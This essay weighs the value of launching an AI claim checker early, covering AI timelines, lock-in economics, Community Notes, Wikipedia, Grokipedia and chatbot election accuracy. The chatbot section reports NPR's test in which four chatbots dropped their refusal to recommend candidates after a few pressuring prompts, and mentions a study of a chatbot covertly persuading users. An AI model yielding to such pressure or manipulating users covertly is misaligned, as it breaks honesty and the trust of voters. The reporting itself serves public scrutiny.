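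If the foundation can launch its local checker in 12 months and others would launch one 16 months later, the early launch helps only with decisions made during those 16 months. No checker would be available before then, and one would be available afterward even without the foundation's work.

Ord's forecast gives a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years. If that chance is spread evenly, there is about a 4% chance that it will arrive during the 16 months. The AI Futures Project's forecast gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will overtake the experts before or around the time the checker launches. If half of the remaining cases fell in the following 16 months, the early launch would matter in 18% to 33% of cases.

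So short timelines make the 16 months several times more valuable, but they also mean the 12-month project would finish too late in a large share of cases. A simpler tool that could launch by spring might be a better choice. Anyone who wants to inform a 2027 decision about slowing AI down would need to move faster still. Long timelines favour slower work, such as building a reputation or training people, over a head start with software that everyone will have by 2030.

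The foundation can't have much confidence in any single date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed. The much larger shift came less than three months later.

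The main reason for it was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had increased the pace 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. But in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%.

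Ord gave his forecasts before METR's estimate, so his 10% for the next three years is probably too low now, but his advice doesn't depend on that number. He argues that people shouldn't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it may not do so until the changes are already happening, when only crude responses will be possible. He wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival. He also wants some people to work on projects that take years, such as founding a research field, because these can be extremely valuable if there turns out to be enough time.

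A large funder can support both short-term and long-term projects, but a small one may do better to choose the kind it is good at and leave the other to someone else. The foundation might spend part of its money on something useful within three months and part on data that will still be useful in ten years. A project that needs exactly two years to become useful depends on the timing falling in the middle of the range.

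### Could helpful tools speed up AI in general?

Building any AI application might also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose a new tool arrives six months sooner because of the foundation, but its success causes powerful AI to arrive one month sooner. People then get only five extra months to use the tool before powerful AI arrives, and everyone else working on safety has one month less to do their work.

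Forethought thinks this effect is very small for applications far from the core of AI research, such as negotiation tools. These applications might speed up AI development by creating excitement and attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from building more powerful models.

Tools that automate research are a harder case, because methods that help with one field may also help with AI development. Forethought recommends comparing the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later. People who think faster AI progress is very dangerous will require a larger benefit. But going without such tools also becomes more harmful as AI shapes more of what happens in the world.

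A checker for local politics would have almost no effect on how fast AI improves. A system that could predict which machine learning experiments will succeed is much more worrying, because AI companies would be among its keenest customers. A funder should decide who will have access to it before paying anyone to build it.

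## Test whether the first tool would be hard to replace

The estimates so far assume that people switch to a better checker as soon as one appears. If the foundation's local checker launches 16 months before a better one, users gain 16 months and then switch. But by then newsrooms may have trained their staff on the first checker, and readers may trust its name. Economists call this lock-in, when a tool or standard stays in use because switching is hard, even though a better one exists. Lock-in can make an early start worth far more than the months gained, or make it harmful, depending on which tool people keep using.

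### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The standard theory comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gave the first full version, but economists usually cite his *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The 1989 paper is a central text on path dependence, where a later outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. It has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

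Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time, each when their old equipment wears out, and have to choose immediately. Half of them are R-types, who would pick A if nobody used either technology, and half are S-types, who would pick B. The next person is equally likely to be either type. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, so the payoffs depend on n_A and n_B, the numbers who have already chosen A and B:

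| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

At first, everyone follows their own taste. But an S-type will give up B for A once

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

From then on, both types choose A, and its lead can only grow. The same happens with B if it gets far enough ahead. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives an example in which people's preferred technology starts with a payoff of 10 and the other with 8, and each new adopter adds 0.1 to the payoff of the technology they choose. A lead of more than 20 adopters then outweighs the two-point preference.

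Suppose two claim checkers compete for newsrooms and a lead of 10 is decisive. Until one of them has that lead, each newsroom is equally likely to choose either, so each choice moves the difference up or down by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until one side has nothing left. If the lead is d, the next choice makes its square either (d + 1)² or (d − 1)², which average d² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by one per newsroom on average, and it has to reach 100, so one checker wins after about 100 newsrooms have chosen, when the count might be 55 to 45.

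Each checker has an even chance of winning, no matter which would be better once thousands of people used it. In Arthur's second example, everybody has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after that. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next person, but B would have been worth 31 if the first 90 people had chosen it.

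A tool is more likely to win if people can see from the start that it's better. If one checker is worth half a point more to every newsroom, and each adopter still adds 0.1, it needs a lead of only 5 newsrooms to win, while its rival needs 15. From an even start, the better checker wins three times out of four. But if the worse one signs up five newsrooms before the better one appears, the odds are even, and if it signs up 15, the better one can't win.

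This is why Arthur thought timing was important for technologies that improve with use. A government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset, when a small push can decide the result. After the market has settled, a small subsidy for the loser has no effect, and a large one may drive out the winner. But he warned that it may be hard to tell early on which technology deserves support.

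The two technologies can share the market if the benefits of extra users eventually level off, as they seem likely to for claim checkers. Corrections from newsrooms help the builder find mistakes, but the builder probably learns much less from the ten-thousandth correction than from the hundredth.

The model also leaves out several features of real markets. Nobody can wait for a better product or choose based on what they expect others to do, and no company can cut its price to attract early users. Arthur made these simplifications to keep the mathematics simple, though he thought expectations could make lock-in worse, because people may join whichever side they expect to win.

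### What the typewriter keyboard does and doesn't prove

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes's early typewriter tended to jam when the typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the letters by trial and error. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and some rivals soon offered more sensible layouts. One had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

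Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. David thought three conditions then made QWERTY the standard. First, typists' skills had to match their machines. Second, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to offices, which gave the next student a reason to learn the same layout. Third, typists couldn't easily relearn, whereas manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. This was settled by the mid-1890s, when better engineering had already removed the original reason for the layout.

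David concluded that the industry had settled too early on the wrong system. As evidence that the system was wrong, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented. The typists' extra speed supposedly repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) and, more briefly, in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Dvorak himself had reportedly run the Navy experiment. In the Navy report, the 14 typists who switched to Dvorak became 75% faster, compared with 28% for 18 typists who received more training on QWERTY. But the report used single first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.

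A 1950s test for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, found the opposite. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speeds on the new keyboard. After that, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill who were also getting extra practice.

Puffert thinks each side is partly right. Switching was probably never worthwhile, but Liebowitz and Margolis didn't answer David's argument about how typing instruction tipped the market towards QWERTY. They cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. So the world may have ended up with a slightly worse keyboard that almost nobody has a good reason to abandon.

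### Harmless, regrettable and remediable lock-in

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of lock-in that people often treat as one. For newsrooms choosing a claim checker, lock-in is harmless if they settle on one of two equally good tools. It is regrettable if they choose the tool that looks better at the time and later find that the other would have served them better, but switching would now cost more than it is worth. It is remediable if they know, or knew when they chose, that a better tool was worth its full cost, and they still fail to take it.

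Liebowitz and Margolis count only the remediable kind as a market failure, and they expect it to be rare because anyone who spots the mistake can profit from fixing it. In Arthur's second example, the owner of B could sell below cost to the first users and raise the price later.

They also describe how Sony lost an early lead in video recorders. Its Betamax went on sale in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. In the summer of 1977, the electronics company RCA began selling recorders in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. Within months, VHS was outselling Betamax.

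Puffert's strongest example on the other side is Britain's small coal wagons. One historian estimates that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%, though another disputes this. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old ones were gone. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

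A free claim checker has a problem more like the railways' than RCA's, because its owner will have no future profits to spend on attracting the first users. If an inferior checker is already established, a funder may have to pay for the switch to a better one.

### Do pioneers keep their lead?

Business research long suggested that being first gave firms an advantage. In one widely used database, pioneers held an average of 29% of their markets. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) pointed out that the database included only surviving firms and relied on their own descriptions of themselves. In it, 52% of firms called themselves pioneers.

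Golder and Tellis instead used published historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and counted only the first firm to sell the product as the pioneer. Light (2022), in *5 Keys To Building Enduring Market Leaders*, gives their main figures. Pioneers failed 47% of the time, averaged a 10% market share, and still led in only 11% of categories. The early market leaders did much better in the long run, and had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Sometimes the gap was much shorter. Remington-Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer in 1951, and IBM followed in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

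In a MarketingProfs article, the same researchers reported similar results from 66 markets. Marvin Lieberman, a management scholar who helped popularize the term "first-mover advantage", now says that first movers don't do well on balance, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

These findings suggest that launching first isn't enough to win, but they don't disprove lock-in. In Arthur's model, a checker wins by getting far enough ahead in users, and a pioneer with only a few customers has almost no lead. Leading brands can stay on top for decades. Golder and Tellis cite a comparison of 25 brands that led their categories in 1923, of which 19 still led in 1983, although household names such as Coca-Cola and Gillette may not be typical.

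*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers did worse in categories where buyers cared more about quality, and better where they cared more about variety. Later entrants can use newer technology to make a better or cheaper product. UCLA Anderson Review describes European mobile phone companies that pioneered second-generation networks and lost their advantage in market share and profits when the third generation arrived. Base models change much faster than phone networks did, so a claim checker's early technical lead is unlikely to last.

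The exception is a service that people join because others already use it, such as a social network, which even a quick follower may struggle to replace. A newsroom can use a claim checker even if no other newsroom does. A platform where rival groups negotiate is much closer to a social network, because all the groups have to use the same one.

### Trust lock-in

The main reason to doubt that evidence about soap and cameras applies to reasoning tools is that a bad reasoning tool can be harder to detect. People who buy a bad razor find out when they next shave, but people who rely on a bad claim checker may never find out, because the checker is how they would normally learn that a claim was false.

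In their 2026 article for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden use the term trust lock-in for a loop in which people adopt the tools they trust and then trust the tools that many others have adopted. The loop is harmless if the tool deserves the trust. But somebody with an agenda might build a tool that looks neutral and use it to manipulate people. They think it may be more likely that a mediocre tool becomes established before better ones exist. Its owner then has a commercial reason to let its answers promote the tool and disparage its rivals.

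They consider this the central risk for tools that track misinformation. Forecasting is safer because a forecaster can build a public record that anyone can check against events. A newsroom comparing two checkers on a disputed claim about immigration has no such record to consult, and the checker it already uses would not be an impartial judge.

Reputations also take years to build, so Finnveden argues in Forethought's *Project ideas* that an institution that wants to be trusted many years from now may need to start building its track record immediately. Whoever fills a niche first may keep a semi-permanent advantage, because later rivals will always have a shorter track record. He also worries that a bad information environment might not correct itself, because badly misled people may no longer have the judgement to recognise a better source. He thinks this problem is worse in ethics and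 other fields without an objective standard.

Personal AI assistants could make this worse by filtering what people see. Finnveden imagines people asking their assistants to protect them from arguments for views they find reprehensible, some of which may be correct. A community might also pressure its members to use such a filter.

These are arguments about what could happen, and nobody has measured how strong the loop is. People who can't judge individual claims might still learn from a friend, a newspaper or a published test which checker is better.

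A rough calculation shows how much depends on those outside sources. Suppose that 80% of newsrooms use a mediocre checker, 20% use a better one, and a tenth of all newsrooms reconsider their choice each year. Among those reconsidering, the newsrooms that test both checkers side by side choose the better one. The rest choose in proportion to current market share, so at first 80% of them choose the mediocre one.

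| Share of reconsidering newsrooms that test both | Time for the better checker to reach half the market |
|---|---|
| All | About 4.5 years |
| 3 in 10 | About 15 years |
| None | Never |

### Should a careful builder hurry or hold back?

Lock-in is a reason to launch a good tool first, but also a reason not to spread a mediocre one. Suppose the foundation could launch a basic checker worth $600,000 a year to its users, 16 months before someone else offers one worth $1 million a year. Before building costs, the early start is worth $800,000. But if users stay with the basic checker for ten years after the better one arrives, they lose $400,000 a year, or $4 million in total. A 20% chance of that is an expected loss of $800,000, which cancels the benefit of starting early.

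If the early checker were worth $900,000 a year, the head start would be worth $1.2 million and the expected loss from lock-in would be only $200,000. A better first version gives users more at the start and reduces their loss if they never switch to a later one.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recognise the conflict but still favour releasing imperfect tools early where adoption is the bottleneck, because people become familiar with them and builders get feedback. They doubt that building the tools in an area earlier makes bad lock-in more likely, since some tool will get the first-mover advantage whenever they are built. They add that it might be bad if the people who worry most about lock-in leave that advantage to others.

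They are right that waiting won't stop another tool from becoming established, especially in general claim checking, where AI companies already sell assistants that can do much of the work. But if someone else would soon launch a similar tool, the foundation's early start gives users a checker only slightly sooner. The value of starting early then depends mainly on how much better the foundation's tool would be. If it is worth $300,000 a year more than the one that would otherwise have become established, launching first could be very valuable, but if both are equally mediocre, it doesn't matter which one becomes established.

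So their reply supports builders with good reason to expect a better tool than the one people would otherwise use. Most builders probably think their tool would be better, so a funder should ask for evidence, such as a blind comparison with the most likely rival.

The reply also leaves out how the date affects the winner's quality. In Arthur's model, the market settles after a certain number of people have chosen, however long that takes. A campaign that persuades 100 newsrooms to pick a checker in 2027 instead of 2029 could settle the market while the checkers are two years less advanced. QWERTY may have won in much the same way, just as better engineering was making its layout unnecessary.

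Settling on a tool early does less harm if its base model is easy to replace, because the tool's accuracy will improve with each new model. Newsrooms would still be stuck with the tool's owner and editorial rules, but not with its 2027 error rate. If the tool were built around the weaknesses of one model, they would be stuck with the error rate too.

If pioneers in this field fail as often as those Golder and Tellis studied, the first tool may win no lasting advantage. That would weaken both the case for rushing and the worry about spreading a mediocre tool. The risk of spreading a mediocre tool is greatest where users can't judge quality themselves, and few products in the historical studies were like that.

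The reply gives builders good reason not to hold back a good tool, but little reason to push a mediocre one. A builder can start earning a reputation without trying to win the whole market. The foundation could run its checker with three newsrooms, publish every verdict with its date, and report how many turned out to be wrong. That would start the track record Finnveden wants while leaving most newsrooms free to choose a checker later.

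### Questions that reveal lock-in

The foundation could estimate what it would cost a typical user to leave by asking a pilot newsroom to spend a week with a rival checker and record the hours spent on training and reconnecting software. If moving takes 40 hours of staff time at $50 an hour, and the rival saves the newsroom $300 a month, the newsroom would recover the $2,000 cost in about seven months. Long contracts and links to a publishing system would raise the cost.

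The test should also cover whether users can take their data with them. A newsroom that has corrected 5,000 verdicts has taught the checker a lot about its standards. If the newsroom can export those corrections in a format other checkers can read, a rival developer can adapt its checker to the newsroom, just as typewriter manufacturers adapted their machines to typists. If the newsroom can't export them, each correction makes switching harder.

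It also matters whether people can use several tools at once. Arthur's model assumes that each person picks one technology and stays with it, but a journalist can paste the same claim into two checkers and look into any disagreement. This makes it easier for a new tool to get started and for people to notice a poor tool's mistakes. An exclusive contract would remove these benefits, and so might a default setting that few people change.

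Finally, the test should cover who decides which tool is better. If the only evidence comes from the tool or its owner, easy switching won't help much, because users won't know that they should leave. Someone independent needs to test the competing tools on the same claims and publish the results where users will see them.

The answers differ a great deal between tools:

| | Forecasting service | Claim checker | Negotiation platform |
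|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving | Usually low | Moderate, and higher if it learns from corrections | High, because everyone has to move together |
| Using two at once | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Judging which is better | Possible once events settle the questions | Hard without independent tests | Partly possible, since each side knows whether it can accept the deal |

A negotiation platform is the most like a keyboard layout, which is hard to replace once many people use it, so its builders should settle the data format and the rules for leaving before they recruit many groups. The main obstacle to replacing the foundation's checker would probably be that users can't tell when a better one is available.

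## Check the lock-in argument against tools already in use

People use Community Notes, Wikipedia and general chatbots to decide what to believe, so these are better tests than typewriters or video recorders of whether an early reasoning tool becomes locked in. A fourth case is lock-in of beliefs themselves, where people and chatbots that learn from each other might get stuck on the same mistake.

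These cases need some caution, because tools that fail early leave few traces. Suppose 100 groups launched early fact-checking tools and five are still running. Someone who studies those five may never hear of the other 95, and will conclude that early tools last. The old research on pioneering brands had the same flaw. Famous survivors can show how an early tool stays in use and what might displace it, but not how likely a new tool is to survive.

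### Community Notes

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes, with sources, to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. At first, a simple majority decided which notes were helpful. The company replaced majority rule with a bridging algorithm in early March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). The algorithm shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

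The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, a way of finding patterns in a large table of ratings. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as

$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where μ is the average rating and i_u is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n. The algorithm learns these values from past ratings, and the viewpoint scale turns out to match left and right in politics closely. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, meaning the approval that shared politics can't explain. A note needs a score of about 0.4 to appear under a post.

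Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. All the left-leaning raters and none of the right-leaning ones find the first note helpful, while three quarters of each group find the second helpful. Majority rule would favour the first note, by 80% to 75%. But if the average rating is 0.3 and the two groups sit at −1 and +1 on the viewpoint scale, the first note scores 0.2 and the second 0.45, so only the second appears.

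The company made this change while the programme was still small. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that fewer than 1,000 people a month wrote a note in most of the programme's first two years. The number grew to about 40,000 by the second half of 2024. If Twitter had invited everyone at the start, it would have had to change the rules for many more people who were used to the old ones.

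#### Effects and delays

The notes seem to work when they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Miller and most of the other authors run the programme, but outside researchers did much of this research. Medical professionals judged 97% of a sample of 205 notes on Covid-19 to be accurate.

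Speed is a bigger problem. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research suggesting that notes may come too late to make a decisive difference. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears, cutting the remaining reposts by 46% prevents only about 9% of the total. Most notes never appear, because only about 10% earn helpful status, and the same study reports that this share has been falling since May 2024.

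#### AI takes over much of the writing

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes alongside people, with only people rating them. X opened Community Notes to AI writers on that basis in September 2025. A year later, the daily number of helpful notes had risen by 86%. One AI writer, built by the Community Notes team, produced 52% of helpful notes in June 2026.

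Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but their figures suggest that AI notes displaced some human notes. For every 100 helpful notes a day before the change, there were 186 a year later. If the main AI writer still had its June share, it wrote about 97 of those, leaving 89 for people and all other AI writers combined. Human writing might have declined anyway. Of the note authors who joined in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who joined in the second half of 2024.

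Outsiders can also enter AI note writers, and here the records include failed attempts. Of 65 accounts that began the qualifying process, 32 published a note and 19 were still active in 2026. A history based only on the active accounts would miss more than two thirds of the attempts.

The system also gives a small advantage to notes that are written first. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes by their own AI with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, but only 13% of the AI notes earned helpful status, against 18% of the human notes. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human note usually came first. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 a typical post was about three hours old when it first reached AI writers. Earlier notes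 collect more ratings, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The AI notes' later arrival therefore partly explains why fewer of them earned helpful status, and X is free to change the scoring rule that put them at a disadvantage.

#### Did the design become a standard?

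YouTube began testing a similar system in 2024, and Meta and TikTok introduced theirs in 2025. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how the programme works across languages, reports that Meta modelled its version on X's. Meta also stopped using outside fact checkers in the United States. In September 2026, it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Meta has suggested that its work with traditional fact checkers could end, according to Bell's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026).

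Meta's results are hard to judge. The company counts 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes after a year and a half. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. The system may also weaken professional fact-checking, which note writers often rely on.

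Starting early had a lasting effect here, since an experiment with fewer than 1,000 monthly writers became the model for several of the world's largest platforms. X probably helped by publishing the code and ratings, which let outsiders recalculate the scores and measure the effects. But the platforms copied the idea without adopting a shared technical standard, so a contributor can't take a good record from X to Facebook, and any platform can drop the idea.

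It is also unclear whether the companies that copied Birdwatch did so because it was the best option. Volunteers cost less than professional fact checkers, and in 2025 Meta had political reasons to stop paying for professional fact checks. If Birdwatch had never existed, Meta might have found another cheap replacement, though probably one with less evidence to support it.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia came after other free online encyclopaedias, including one from its own founders. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger opened Nupedia in March 2000, with articles written by experts and a seven-stage review. It produced about two dozen finished articles before it closed in 2003. Wikipedia began in January 2001 as a quick way to draft material for Nupedia. Anyone could edit it, and after a year it had roughly 18,000 articles.

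Nupedia's review process made each article more trustworthy but produced very few articles. Wikipedia's early articles were often poor, but readers who noticed a mistake could fix it in a minute, and some of them kept editing. Later rivals couldn't draw enough of these editors away. Sanger's Citizendium, which opened to the public in 2007, gave experts authority over articles again and remained small. Google's Knol offered authors a share of advertising revenue in 2008 and closed in 2012.

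Wikipedia is easy to copy because its licence lets anyone reuse the articles. But a copy starts going out of date the next day unless the editors move too. Wikipedia had more than 250,000 active editors a month in 2026, and each has a reason to work where the readers and other editors already are. This is the kind of increasing return Arthur described, and it has lasted for 25 years.

#### What AI answers do to the traffic

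Google now often answers a search with an AI summary, so people have less reason to click through to Wikipedia. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimated the effect using articles that exist in many languages, and found that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. That is less than 1% of Wikipedia's total page views, which exceed 130 billion a year, or nearly 11 billion a month. The loss is a larger share of English Wikipedia's visits, because the total covers every language and one visit can include several page views.

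Evidence about chatbots is weaker. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that Wikipedia page views may have fallen after ChatGPT's release, particularly for articles similar to what ChatGPT would write, but that the direct effect is uncertain. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that effects on readership vary by topic and effects on editing have been muted.

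ChatGPT hurt Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, much more. The number of new questions fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow also had a large community and years of answers, but a programmer who got a good answer from ChatGPT no longer needed that community. An early lead in users therefore protects a tool only against replacements that also need those users.

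#### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by its AI model Grok. Grokipedia doesn't need to recruit writers, so it avoids the problem that defeated Citizendium and Knol. But it still depends on Wikipedia. Earlier researchers called it a "synthetic derivative" of Wikipedia with much longer articles, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that Grokipedia was more likely to have rewritten Wikipedia pages that had more references.

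The rewriting doesn't seem to have improved the sources. *What did Elon change?* (2025) sorted both sites' citations using the ratings that Wikipedia editors give to common sources:

| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Most citations fall outside these groups, and the comparison favours Wikipedia because its own editors drew up the list. Anyone who thinks those editors are biased will not accept the list as impartial, which is the difficulty we would expect from trust lock-in. However, Grokipedia also cites sites near the bottom of outside ratings, according to the study.

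Political articles are a fairer test of the bias that Grokipedia's supporters complain about. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* cites earlier work which found that both sites mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. These studies compare articles, not reader numbers, so they can't show whether people are switching.

The lasting effects of Wikipedia's early start are its community and the text that community produced. Nupedia had the same founders and started ten months earlier, but it gained nothing from being first. Even if readers stop visiting Wikipedia, its articles will still shape what they read through Google's summaries, chatbots and Grokipedia. The danger is that people who don't visit the site won't become editors.

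### General chatbots

A new claim checker has to compete with assistants that many people already use. According to a Pew survey, about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR).

Fewer people rely on them for elections, though the number is still very large. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September, before the midterms. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to get information about how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

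#### How often the answers are wrong

In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) describes a study for her non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, that tested seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate information, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate on voting questions was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

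*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) cites another study, which found that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. That is a looser standard than Gardner's, since an answer can be incomplete without containing errors.

The companies disputed some of this, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story. Anthropic said the researchers had reached Claude partly through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had compared the interface with Claude's website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

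NPR also ran its own test, in which five chatbots at first refused to recommend candidates in New York. Four produced lists after two or three prompts, such as one saying the voter was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one September week included a request for advice on how to vote. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains the wrong deadlines, because the non-profit took its questions from common Google searches.

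The alternative to a chatbot isn't always better. In an earlier test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. Yamil Velez, who studied hidden AI persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over AI, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. He added that most voters won't spend hours researching in a county clerk's office.

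#### Would people switch to a better one?

Businesses that buy tokens switch models quickly, as they did in 2026 when they moved to cheaper ones. A company can run 500 of its own tasks through two models, compare the results and costs, and switch by changing a line of code.

A voter doesn't have 500 answers to compare, and may never learn that an answer they received was wrong. Suppose people notice one in ten of the wrong answers they get. Someone who asks five voting questions then has about a 16% chance of noticing at least one mistake if the assistant is wrong a third of the time, and about a 5% chance if it is wrong a tenth of the time. Most users of either assistant would notice no mistakes and see no reason to switch, even though switching would be free and take minutes.

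Some evidence suggests that people notice quality. In the hidden persuasion experiment, users were less willing to keep the chatbot that had covertly argued with them. But the experiment measured what users intended to do, and they had been given the chatbot for a study. A better test would show people the error rates of several chatbots and track which ones they used over the following months.

Chatbots as a group have become an incumbent in the four years since ChatGPT's release. It is too early to say whether starting first has given any one of them a lasting advantage, because the companies have replaced their models several times while keeping the same names. This makes a known brand more useful to its owner, since people may trust a new, unproven model because an earlier one with the same name was reliable. It also means that a chatbot that answers questions about registration deadlines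 poorly in 2026 may answer them well by 2028.

### When people and chatbots learn from each other

Switching tools won't help much if the tools have already changed what everyone believes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how this might happen. Suppose 100 residents of a town each have a weak suspicion that a bridge is unsafe. A chatbot learns from their conversations and tells each of them that the bridge is probably unsafe. Each resident becomes more confident because they treat this as new evidence, even though their own suspicion helped produce it. The chatbot then learns from the more confident residents.

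Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who each make noisy observations of some unknown quantity. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each person's reported belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and 0.1 means counting it as a tenth as strong. The group becomes permanently confident in a false value if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

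With 100 people, any weights above 0.1 are enough. Below the threshold, the group eventually reaches the truth, because fresh observations outweigh the echo.

Whether this makes lock-in almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users depends on how the weights change as the group grows. If the AI gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), which makes it about as confident as its average user, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to trust each voice less in a larger group, and that fact-checking and an AI's independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

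#### The simulation and the chat data

Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised the group's opinions and everyone updated their own. On all four subjects, the group's opinions converged near either 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

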